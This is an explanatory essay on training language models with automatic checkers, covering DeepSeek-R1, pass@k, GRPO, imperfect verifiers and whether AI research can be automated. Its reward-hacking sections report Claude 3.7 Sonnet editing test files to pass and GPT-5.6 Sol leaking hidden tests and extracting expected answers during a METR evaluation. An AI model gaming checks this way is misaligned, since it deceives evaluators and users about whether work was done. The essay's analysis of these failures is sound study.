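DeepSeek used no reward model for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking in large training runs. For general requests, where it had no checker, it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses that an earlier DeepSeek model, rather than people, had compared. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of DeepSeek-R1's final reinforcement learning stage, because more steps might have led to reward hacking. By contrast, it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero against checkers for all 10,400 steps.

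### What DeepSeek-R1 showed

DeepSeek tested DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with numerical answers. Its average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor's. This training included no worked solutions for it to imitate. Its responses grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Its score and response length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length at step 8,200, so part of the gain depended on room for longer reasoning.

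Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude that the key was hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, not large-scale human annotation. Their paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, is the peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's account.

The full DeepSeek-R1 was trained in several stages, and its scores rose mostly on what each stage rewarded. The stage that concentrated on reasoning raised its AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. On two benchmarks that estimate how much people would like a model's answers, the same stage had mixed results, with AlpacaEval 2.0 rising from 50.1% to 55.8% and Arena-Hard falling from 77.0% to 73.2%. The last stage, which added preference rewards, raised AlpacaEval 2.0 from 62.1% to 87.6% and Arena-Hard from 75.6% to 92.3%, while the AIME score hardly changed.

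This fits the view that models improve at whatever their developers can reward. It also shows that scores can rise quickly without a checker. However, both preference benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's prompt format to produce the comparisons for its reward model, so some of the gain may come from matching the preferences of AI judges.

Later work has applied similar training to more kinds of task. Ding and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for coding and research agents, which take many steps before they receive a reward. Training can then stall or collapse, because it is hard to tell from a single late reward which steps helped. Some projects try to identify those steps, and one reconstructs exactly what an agent did so that the reward doesn't depend on a summary. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a shift from checkers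 for mathematics and code to AI judges that score answers against weighted criteria.

### Choosing among many attempts

A checker remains useful after training, when a model can attempt the same problem many times. Researchers call the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds on only 2% of attempts therefore has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one correct solution in 100 attempts.

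A correct attempt is of little use unless somebody can identify it. Choosing an attempt at random gives a 2% chance of success, while a perfect checker raises it to the full 87%. Google's AlphaEvolve, which Wei describes as a very clever form of guess-and-check, relies on this kind of selection.

Choosing among a model's answers without a checker works best when the model is already good at the problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%, because a model that is usually right tends to repeat the right answer. If a model were right in only 2% of its attempts, this method would choose any wrong answer that appeared more often.

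A reward model can choose the attempt it scores highest, but Liu and colleagues warn that more attempts also make it easier to find a bad answer that the reward model overrates. OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, by making 1,024 attempts at each problem. Toner notes that OpenAI did not disclose how it chose each answer to submit.

Developers can use an answer key to train a model or grade an exam, but not to select an answer to a problem that nobody has solved. Software tests and proof checkers are more useful for new work because they can accept a solution that nobody has seen before. But if the model has no chance of producing such a solution, more attempts won't help.

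Developers can also train models on selected attempts. To prepare examples for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-R1-Zero write several solutions to each problem and kept those with correct answers and readable reasoning. With a checker, developers can therefore use extra computing power to produce better examples for the next model.

### Performance beyond the human examples

A language model first learns by predicting text, most of it written by people. Developers can then train it to imitate good human solutions, but Guo and colleagues argue that this caps its performance at the level of the examples and keeps it from finding better methods that people don't use. An automatic checker can reward any method that reaches a correct answer, including one that no person has written down.

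The precedent is the board game Go, whose rules determine who has won, so a program can score a finished game without an expert judging the moves. AlphaZero, a system from the AI company DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than the best human players. Toner observes that human-level performance was an irrelevant threshold for AlphaZero, since it could keep learning to beat itself. She expects AI to have the best chance of far exceeding human performance in subjects where a program can grade the answers.

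A Go program that plays itself always has an opponent at its own level, so it never runs out of suitable practice. Mathematics has no opponent, so somebody has to supply new problems that are hard enough to learn from but not too hard for the program to solve.

In *RESYN* (2026), He, Weir and colleagues automated part of this work. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 keywords and had it write programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. After filtering, 418 programs remained. One generates a grid of numbers, and the task is to find the path with the lowest total from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. Its checker computes the lowest total with a standard algorithm, so the model that wrote the puzzle doesn't need to be able to solve it by reasoning.

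Training on these puzzles raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, from 65.9% to 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Variety mattered as well as quantity. With the total fixed at about 16,000 puzzles, training on 400 kinds of puzzle gave a score of 75.2%, compared with 69.9% for 100 kinds and 71.2% for 25. Developers can therefore create some of the practice that self-play provided in Go, though these puzzles are very different from research mathematics.

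### Explanation, forecast or definition

Wei supports his law by noting that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to check. But he also says that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular, so his evidence includes few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models check answers more accurately on tasks they also solve more accurately. That doesn't settle the matter either, because a task may be easy both to solve and to check.

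To test the law as an explanation, researchers need to vary the quality of the checking while keeping the tasks similar. He and colleagues came close to this when they trained a small model. In one version of the training, Claude wrote a program to check the model's answers. In another, Claude worked out each answer by reasoning, and training rewarded the model for matching it. The model reached 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard with the checking programs and 68.8% with Claude's reasoned answers, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on the more reliable source of rewards.

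On a harder benchmark, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the two versions scored almost the same, 14.6% and 14.3%. A program did the scoring in both versions, so the experiment supports the low-noise condition more than it supports the whole law.

The law has no deadline, but elsewhere in the essay Wei predicts that any solvable problem that meets all five conditions will be solved in the next few years. If a problem that meets them is still unsolved by then, whether it counts against the prediction depends on what "solvable" means.

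The blogger Alperen Keles tests the idea with prime factorisation, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a certain number. Anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the enormous numbers used in cryptography. Training helps little because a wrong answer doesn't show how wrong it is. Keles concludes that a useful checker must show progress, as comparing two games or two programs can. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* uses computational complexity to make a similar point, that a task can have one definite answer for every input and still be intractable to compute.

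A reasonable reading of "possible to solve" is that some practical method exists, whether or not anyone has found it. The claim is then a real forecast, but nobody can say in advance which unsolved problems it covers, and a defender can always explain a failure by saying the problem was impossible. Two other readings are less reasonable. If the phrase means only that an answer exists, factoring large numbers is a counterexample for now. If it means that AI can learn to solve the task, the claim is true by definition and isn't a prediction.

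Wei's claim about the ease of training is easier to defend because it compares tasks. It implies that, of two tasks of similar difficulty, the more checkable one will be easier to train on. Factoring doesn't contradict this claim because it lacks graded reward, which is one of Wei's own conditions. The law also predicts that AI will improve at open-ended tasks if people find better ways to check them.

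### Other explanations for the same strength

Mathematics and programming are easier to check than other work, but models also learn from a large amount of text about them. DeepSeek trained the base model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), including a substantial amount of mathematics and code. The company says this material enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones. Without it, the model could not have scored 15.6% on AIME before reinforcement learning began, and the checker might have had few correct attempts to reward.

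DeepSeek found that some of the web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have absorbed some of their reasoning. This text can't by itself explain the rise to 77.9% on AIME, because the model had already read it before reinforcement learning began, but it may explain why reinforcement learning was so effective. If so, training with a checker might deserve less of the credit for the rise than it appears to.

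Commercial demand may also contribute, but it does not by itself explain why AI is stronger on checkable tasks, since customers would also pay for reliable legal analysis or business planning. Toner notes that coding has been a very lucrative use of language models, and that success in mathematics and code impresses people because many find both difficult. Where a checker makes training possible, demand more clearly influences which tasks companies choose. For example, a poem that must satisfy formal constraints is easy to check, yet Toner sees little sign that developers are concentrating on such poems, because few people need them.

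AI companies also employ many programmers, who can tell when a model's code is good or bad. This helps explain the strength in programming, but it is less convincing for the sciences, where DeepSeek-R1-Zero also did well on graduate-level questions. Its makers had 22,000 multiple-choice science questions for training, nearly half of them on chemistry, and graded the model's answers against answer keys. Even in programming, expertise helps partly through checking, since programmers know how to write tests.

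DeepSeek's results within programming help to separate these explanations. DeepSeek-R1 reached a rating of 2,029 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, ahead of 96.3% of human competitors. On repairs to real software, DeepSeek reported no great improvement over its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. It blamed slow evaluation in software engineering, which had kept it from using reinforcement learning there on a large scale. Both kinds of programming have plenty of training text and draw on the same expertise, and real repairs have the more obvious market. The difference in results matches the speed of the checks better than it matches any rival explanation.

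The comparison is not a controlled experiment, since repairs also require a model to understand a large existing project. The diagnosis is also DeepSeek's own. The company planned to speed up training by running slow tests in the background. The best score on SWE-bench Verified later rose to 80.9%, but other leading developers publish too little about their training to show how much of that rise came from faster checking.

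## Limits of learning from an automatic check

Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. This assumes that a model can learn from the checker's results, but on the hardest problems, all of a model's attempts may fail, leaving it no successes to learn from. Other objections are that training with a checker mostly makes a model more consistent at what it could already do, and that real checkers make mistakes, which a model can learn to exploit.

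### When every attempt fails

Under GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts if they all fail, because all the advantages are then zero. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of a thousand. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%, so only about one group in 125 is useful. Doubling the group to 16 attempts raises the chance to just 1.6%. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model gets the least to learn from problems just beyond its reach, even though it needs those problems most.

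The chance of success also falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning, according to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026). If a solution takes 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes all 20 in about 0.08% of attempts. But small improvements at each step can raise that rate substantially. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate at each step to 90%, the model completes the solution in 12% of attempts, and about 65% of groups of eight attempts contain a success.

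This is a good argument for training on easier problems first. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), an analysts' newsletter, reports that one stage of training Alibaba's Qwen models used fewer than 4,000 questions, chosen to be as hard as possible but still within the model's range. Problems that are too easy are no use to GRPO either, since a group of eight successes has no differences to learn from. *UI-Mate* (2026), a Tencent report on an agent that operates desktop software, describes training that drops groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and favours tasks on which recent attempts had mixed results.

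Partial credit can also help. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) examines programming problems that a model had failed on every attempt. Rewarding only programs that passed all the tests produced no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress soon levelled off. Training succeeded when it began with partial credit and then switched to rewarding only programs that passed all the tests. Even after the switch, the model passed all the tests in fewer than 1% of attempts for about 450 training steps before improving rapidly.

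Giving a model partial credit during training doesn't always teach it to solve the whole problem. In one experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model's average partial reward rose to about 0.6 while its rate of exactly correct answers stayed at zero.

Developers can instead strengthen the model before reinforcement learning. *iCoder-27B* (2026), which describes a model for chip design and graphics-processor code, selected tasks that its starting model had failed in all four attempts and that a teacher model had solved. It trained the model on the teacher's verified solutions first and used RLVR afterwards. Cai and colleagues used only 20 problems in each of three rounds. They picked problems near the limit of what their model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions and then returned to reinforcement learning.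 Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. This approach works only if a person or another model can already solve the problems.

The zero advantage also comes from algorithms that subtract the group average, not from checkers in general. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, gave every wrong attempt a reward of −1 regardless of how the rest of its group did. Training then makes the mistakes less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else, including solutions the model has rarely tried.

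### New ability or better selection

A model's score on a single attempt can rise because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, to tell these apart. If a model has gained new abilities, it should beat its earlier version even when both have hundreds of attempts at each problem.

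The paper compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a starting model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

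A test with two problems shows how both results can hold. Suppose the starting model solves the first problem in 10% of attempts and the second in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average score on one attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the starting model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only the first.

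With so many attempts, a starting model might guess some of the numerical answers correctly. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest problems the models had solved. In a set of school mathematics problems, each model had answered 25 such problems. The starting model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of its 25, and the trained model on 23. The programming results showed the same pattern, even though a lucky guess there would have to pass every test. On AIME 2024, the starting model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

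Training on a stronger model's solutions did improve results, however many attempts the model was given. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR methods keep a model within the limits of its base model, but they don't claim that reinforcement learning must do so. They suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration and tasks with many steps might overcome these limits.

The strongest later argument on the same side is a mathematical one from Liu (2026), who in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* treats training as moving probability among a fixed set of strategies. If each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems, any improvement in the average score on one attempt must lower the success rate on at least one problem. If the hardest problems also depend entirely on strategies that are below average overall, the starting model must score higher than the trained model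 once both have enough attempts. The trade-off disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. The theorem explains the results of Yue and colleagues well, but because it assumes a fixed set of strategies, it can't establish that real models never learn new ones.

Chen and colleagues have the best evidence on the other side. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tracked the problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. The trained model could solve some of these, but it could no longer solve a larger number of problems that it could solve before. Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to training too long on problems that the model could already solve. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, the average score on two benchmarks hardly changed when the model had one attempt at each problem, from 37.3% to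 37.7%, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% when it had 256.

Chance affects the count of newly solvable problems. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so a problem can look impossible in one test and solvable in the next. A second experiment, by Chen and colleagues, depends less on individual problems. They trained a model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, and on difficult benchmarks it solved a larger share of problems within 256 attempts than the starting model did. They then developed a method that concentrates on problems with few or no successes. It raised the result on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3% (from 16 to 19 of 30 problems), but raised results on three other benchmarks by at most 0.4 points.

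Other results suggest that whether training extends what a model can solve depends on the model and the task. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* reports that detailed rewards led a small model to valid solutions that differed from the reference ones. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), cites a project in which long training extended what a model could solve on some difficult coding tasks but plateaued on others. In *Jais 3* (2026), a developer's report on its own Arabic-language models, training raised pass@1 more than pass@16 for every model with 3.7 billion parameters or more. The exception was the smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, whose pass@16 in mathematics rose by 44 points. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the model could not have solved these problems before training, but a gain this large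 makes it less likely that the model only got better at selecting among solutions it could already produce.

On balance, RLVR in these experiments mostly made models more consistent, and added some new ability near the limit of what they could already do. Consistency is still very useful to anyone who can't check the answers. But if it accounts for most of the gain, progress on checkable tasks also depends on better starting models, which a checker alone won't produce. None of the experiments covers the models that score highest on FrontierMath, so they can't show how much of the rise in FrontierMath scores came from new ability.

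### What an imperfect checker lets through

So far we have assumed that the checker is always right. Suppose instead that it accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right then depends on how often the model is right. The table shows what happens to 100,000 attempts.

| Chance that an attempt is right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
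|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 500 | 1% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 980 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 91% |

If the model is right with probability p, and the checker accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p)). More attempts produce more accepted answers but don't change this share. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, someone who takes the first accepted answer will be wrong about nine times out of ten.

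GRPO treats a wrong answer that the checker accepts exactly like a right one. If the checker accepts only one attempt in a group of eight, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size, even if it is wrong. Unrelated mistakes may do little lasting harm, because each pushes the model in a different direction. But if the accepted wrong answers share a fault, such as skipping a case that the tests don't cover, training makes that fault more frequent.

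A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If each check accepts 1% of wrong answers, only 0.01% pass both, and the share of wrong answers in the last row falls from 91% to about 9%. Software tests are seldom that independent, because a person who forgot a case in the first set of tests may forget it again in the second. OpenAI found lax tests in SWE-bench Pro, which shows that such gaps remain in widely used test sets.

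Checkers that reject right answers understate how often a model succeeds. Chen and colleagues scored a response as correct if any of the answers it marked as final was right, instead of requiring the answer in one particular place. This raised the starting model's scores on every benchmark. They infer that some of the early gains from RLVR come from learning to put answers in the expected format.

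### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, a model learns to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts. A 1% error rate measured on ordinary wrong answers is therefore a poor guide to how often the checker will fail against such a model. Patel and AJ describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down instead of stacking it.

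Language models have found similar shortcuts in programming. Patel and AJ report that an outside evaluator caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet editing the test file so that every test passed, instead of fixing the code. They say Claude's developer, Anthropic, greatly reduced such behaviour in Claude 4 with better training environments, clearer rewards and monitoring. But the problem persisted in the industry, and a year later it made one of OpenAI's models very hard to measure.

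METR (2026) published a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

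METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. The 11.3-hour figure may be too low because the model might have solved some of the tasks if it had not cheated. The 270-hour figure includes tasks as successes even though the model did not do the work.

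METR concluded, partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals in software and research tasks. It also notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. The test did not show that OpenAI's training caused the cheating, but reinforcement learning against software tests would reward the same behaviour whenever it went undetected.

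### Repairing a checker

Because each new task needs its own checker, developers increasingly write checkers automatically and then test them. *UI-Mate* requires every checker to reject the state of the computer before the agent starts and to accept a reference solution. If R is the checker's verdict, E₀ the starting state and E* the reference solution, the requirement is

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1.

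The first condition catches tasks that are already complete at the start and checkers that accept anything, while the second catches checkers that nobody can satisfy.

A bad checker can still meet both conditions. Suppose the task is to sort a spreadsheet by date. A checker that only looks at whether the file has changed will reject the untouched file and accept the sorted one, but it will also accept a file whose contents the agent has deleted. A checker that compares the file with the reference byte for byte also meets both conditions, but it rejects a correctly sorted file saved with slightly different settings. And if the reference solution and the checker are based on the same misreading of the instruction, the checker will accept the reference solution even though it is wrong.

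The Tencent team therefore uses one program to prepare the task and another to write the checker. The second program receives the instruction and the resulting state, but not how the reference solution was produced. The team then tests whether the checker rejects a successful result that has been altered to be plausible but wrong, and whether it accepts a different legitimate result. Real attempts by agents reveal further faults, such as a shortcut that earns a reward. After each repair, the checker has to pass all the earlier tests again.

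These tests would catch both of the faulty spreadsheet checkers, but a few examples can't establish a very low error rate. To have a 95% chance of exposing a checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers, a developer would need to try about 300 randomly chosen wrong answers. Carefully chosen ones should expose faults sooner. But an error rate of 1% is far too high for a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts. To keep wrong answers below 10% of those accepted, the checker could accept only about one wrong answer in 9,000, and a developer would need about 27,000 random trials to have the same chance of exposing a fault that rare. A model in training routinely makes that many attempts, so it may well find the fault before the developer does.

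### The checkable tasks most affected

These limits affect competition mathematics less than most tasks. Its problems range from easy to very hard, so a model can nearly always practise on some that it solves only part of the time, and developers can keep the answer key where the model can't reach it. Lean is even less likely to accept a wrong proof, as long as the formal statement is right. But it gives no credit for an almost finished proof, so a model may never succeed on a hard theorem unless someone breaks it into smaller results that the model can prove separately.

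Long software and computer-use tasks are much more exposed to models passing the tests without doing the task. An attempt can fail at any of many steps, and the tests cover only part of what the program should do. The model also works on a computer that may hold the tests or even the answer. For such tasks, protecting the tests better may matter as much as adding computing power.

Problems that nobody has solved are even harder to learn from, because no teacher can supply a solution. Correct answers may also be so rare that most of the answers a slightly unreliable checker accepts are wrong. A proof checker or an exact measurement is therefore far more useful for these problems than a set of tests that is right 99% of the time.

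## Two views on whether open-ended research will follow

Proof checkers and exact measurements can't show whether a research question is worth a year of work. If AI's strength comes mainly from automatic checking, open-ended research should lag behind mathematics and programming. Anthropic, which develops Claude, argues that it may follow anyway. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are doubtful, as is Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. Toner takes a middle position.

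The two views mostly concern research on AI itself, because an AI system that did this research well would speed up its own development. If a system could design and build its successor without human help, that would be recursive self-improvement. Some forecasters expect this to cause explosive progress, in which each improvement brings the next one sooner.

### Anthropic's argument

Building a new model takes engineering, such as writing code and supervising training, and research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude can already run a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person, and can work out the method when given a goal. But it remains much weaker at choosing goals, and Anthropic considers the objection that choosing goals is the part that matters most.

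Anthropic's main answer is that most progress in AI is incremental. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is good at this kind of work. Anthropic concludes that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments researchers can run and how soon they get results.

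A shortage of important ideas could still limit the pace of research, however. Suppose each important idea supports five years of incremental work, and AI makes this work ten times faster. Researchers would then exhaust an idea in six months and have to wait for the next one. Anthropic's answer is stronger if important ideas are rare because experiments are slow, since faster experiments would also produce those ideas sooner.

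Anthropic also suggests that research judgement may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire. It compares this with explaining why a joke is funny, working out what another person believes, and solving linguistic riddles, which models once did badly. The comparison is encouraging because explaining a joke has no answer key either. But a reader can tell in seconds whether the explanation is right, and people have written a great deal about jokes, while few researchers write down why they rejected a question.

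The last part of the argument rests on Anthropic's own measurements. The company says every capability it can measure has so far followed the same upward curve, including ones that are harder to score, such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks.

Whether two skills follow the same curve depends on how each is measured, and *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that AI capability has no good scale. Suppose one model's chance of outscoring another on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. These are two equal steps on a rating scale like Elo, but they don't show that its mathematical ability grew by two equal amounts. Success rates also can't exceed 100%, so very different skills can produce similar S-shaped curves. Similar curves are therefore weak evidence that research judgement is improving as fast as programming.

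Anthropic also uses "open-ended" for any problem where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. In its example, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag. Nobody knew the cause in advance, but engineers could easily check the fix by seeing whether the jobs still crashed. Progress on such problems is weak evidence of progress on tasks where nobody can check the result so directly.

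Anthropic acknowledges that the trend could stall, because more computing power and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Progress would then need a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely, and thinks the most likely future is one in which AI does much of the work of AI development while people still set directions and judge results. It also considers full recursive self-improvement possible but not inevitable.

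### Three routes from checkable tasks to research

Anthropic doesn't explain how a model would acquire research judgement. Skills learned on checkable tasks could carry over, or the model could be trained on open-ended work graded by machines. Developers could also divide research into checkable steps, which would make judgement less necessary. Any of these could work even if the others failed.

Carry-over from checkable tasks to open-ended research would take developers the least work, because it needs no new checker. Toner points out that models trained heavily on mathematics and code have learned to notice some of their mistakes, go back and try again. They have also learned to break a problem into smaller ones and combine the answers. Both skills should help an agent carry out a research project, but it is less clear that they would help it choose one.

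Using AI to grade open-ended work would make training on that work more like the training that succeeded in mathematics. An AI judge can assess almost anything, including a research plan or a legal analysis, and it doesn't need to be able to do the work itself. Toner says she is a terrible designer but can still tell a high-quality logo from an amateur one. The danger is that the judge's scores won't reflect what the developers care about, and she thinks only experiments can show where they do.

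Dividing research into steps fits Anthropic's picture of incremental progress best. A training program's speed and a model's benchmark score are both checkable. Ord gives an early example in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026. A DeepMind system found a slightly faster way to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers on which language models run. Ord guesses that this might make the next chips a thousandth faster. Such gains can add up without the model using any research judgement. But somebody has to choose the steps, and a project that passes every check can still answer an uninteresting question.

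Outsiders can't always tell which route a developer has used. OpenAI trained Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Toner isn't sure whether OpenAI had found a way to check browsing on a large scale, or whether training on mathematics and code had made the underlying model so quick to learn that a little practice at browsing was enough.

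### Why Kapoor, Narayanan and Ord expect a lag

Hill-climbing means making small changes and keeping those that raise a score. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that hill-climbing on checkable tasks can speed up progress in narrow areas, such as making AI systems more efficient. They don't think it will lead to explosive progress or to recursive self-improvement across all areas. They base this partly on a study in which agents attempted the research questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' own authors rejected both results.

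Even agents that could do such research might face other bottlenecks, including limited computing power and the need for data from real-world experiments. Some bottlenecks are hard to foresee because they haven't yet limited progress. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that few people foresaw how important energy supply would be before companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

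They present their findings as tentative. They acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate and say they sought out collaborators who don't all share it. They leave open whether AI progress has to wait for open-ended research. If it doesn't, AI could advance quickly while agents remain bad at such research.

Ord's doubts depend on the same uncertainty. He says that programmers know what they want and type it in, whereas AI researchers don't know which change to a model's design would solve a long-standing problem, and he sees little evidence that AI systems can find out. He thinks even instantaneous programming might not bring advanced AI much closer. But he says that if AI research is mainly hill-climbing, growth in AI's abilities could be explosive.

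In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord contrasts hill-climbing with rare creative ideas such as connectionism, the approach of building intelligence from networks of simple units. He thinks current models may manage hill-climbing but have not shown that they can produce such ideas. He therefore disagrees with Anthropic less about what models can do now than about how much progress the field can make by hill-climbing.

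Ord makes a similar distinction within mathematics. An AI system disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points, and Ord was impressed that it connected two areas nobody had known were related. But somebody had already decided that the conjecture was interesting. Before Claude Shannon invented information theory, nobody could state the questions the theory answers. Ord considers inventing such a theory a greater achievement than proving a difficult theorem, and says AI systems haven't shown they can do it, though he doesn't claim they never will.

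### Learning from research results

Research also gives a model much less to learn from than a mathematics problem does, partly because feedback can be very slow for skills without an automatic checker. In an example from 80,000 Hours, an AI system learning by trial and error to run a café at a profit would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Feedback comes faster in AI research, because experiments run on computers and small models can stand in for large ones. But a finding about small models may not hold for large ones, and testing a large model takes time and a great deal of computing power.

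Feedback is also scarce, even on checkable tasks. When a model learns to predict text, every token gives it something to learn from. But the Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may take thousands or even millions of tokens to yield one bit of information, enough to answer one yes-or-no question.

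A pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit of information, and only when an attempt is equally likely to pass or fail. If an attempt passes with probability p, the average information is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), or about 0.08 bits when 1% of attempts pass. An agent might spend weeks on a research project and learn only that it failed. It would learn much more from an expert's written criticism, but that would take the expert's time.

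Experts often disagree about research, too. Some of Kapoor and Narayanan's co-authors thought the agents in their study lacked creativity, while others thought the agents stuck to their early ideas and couldn't make good use of criticism. Developers would need to know which diagnosis was right to fix the problem. Anonymous peer review might not settle such disputes. Kapoor and Narayanan say that reviews in AI are often poor and that papers often go to reviewers with the wrong expertise.

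Finally, a researcher meets each problem only once. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that jobs require judgement a hundred times a day, on tasks that change daily even for the same person. It concludes that a fixed set of practised skills won't automate even one job. GRPO compares many attempts at the same problem, but a research question is no longer open once somebody has answered it.

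Developers can test a model on old questions if it hasn't read the answers. They can also use past decisions that turned out badly, as Anthropic did when it tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments from its own researchers' work. But somebody still has to judge whether the model's alternative would have been better, because nobody tried it.

Research judgement can be learned despite these obstacles, because human researchers acquire it from the same slow and disputed feedback. But people need far fewer examples than current models do. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, says his toddler can see one pig and then recognise others that look very different, even in drawings. Ord agrees that better learning must be possible, but he calls the need for so many examples the Achilles heel of deep learning and says this weakness hasn't improved much.

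Many copies of a model could also pool their experience, which Ord thinks would help with situations that are rare in any one workplace but common across thousands. It would help much less with events that happen once in a decade, because even many copies can't learn from something that hasn't happened yet. The obstacles are therefore serious for today's training methods, but a method that learned from fewer examples would reduce all of them.

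### How much a slow part holds back the whole

Even if research judgement lags, AI can speed up the work around it. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how much this helps. Let f be the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s the number of times faster that part becomes. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

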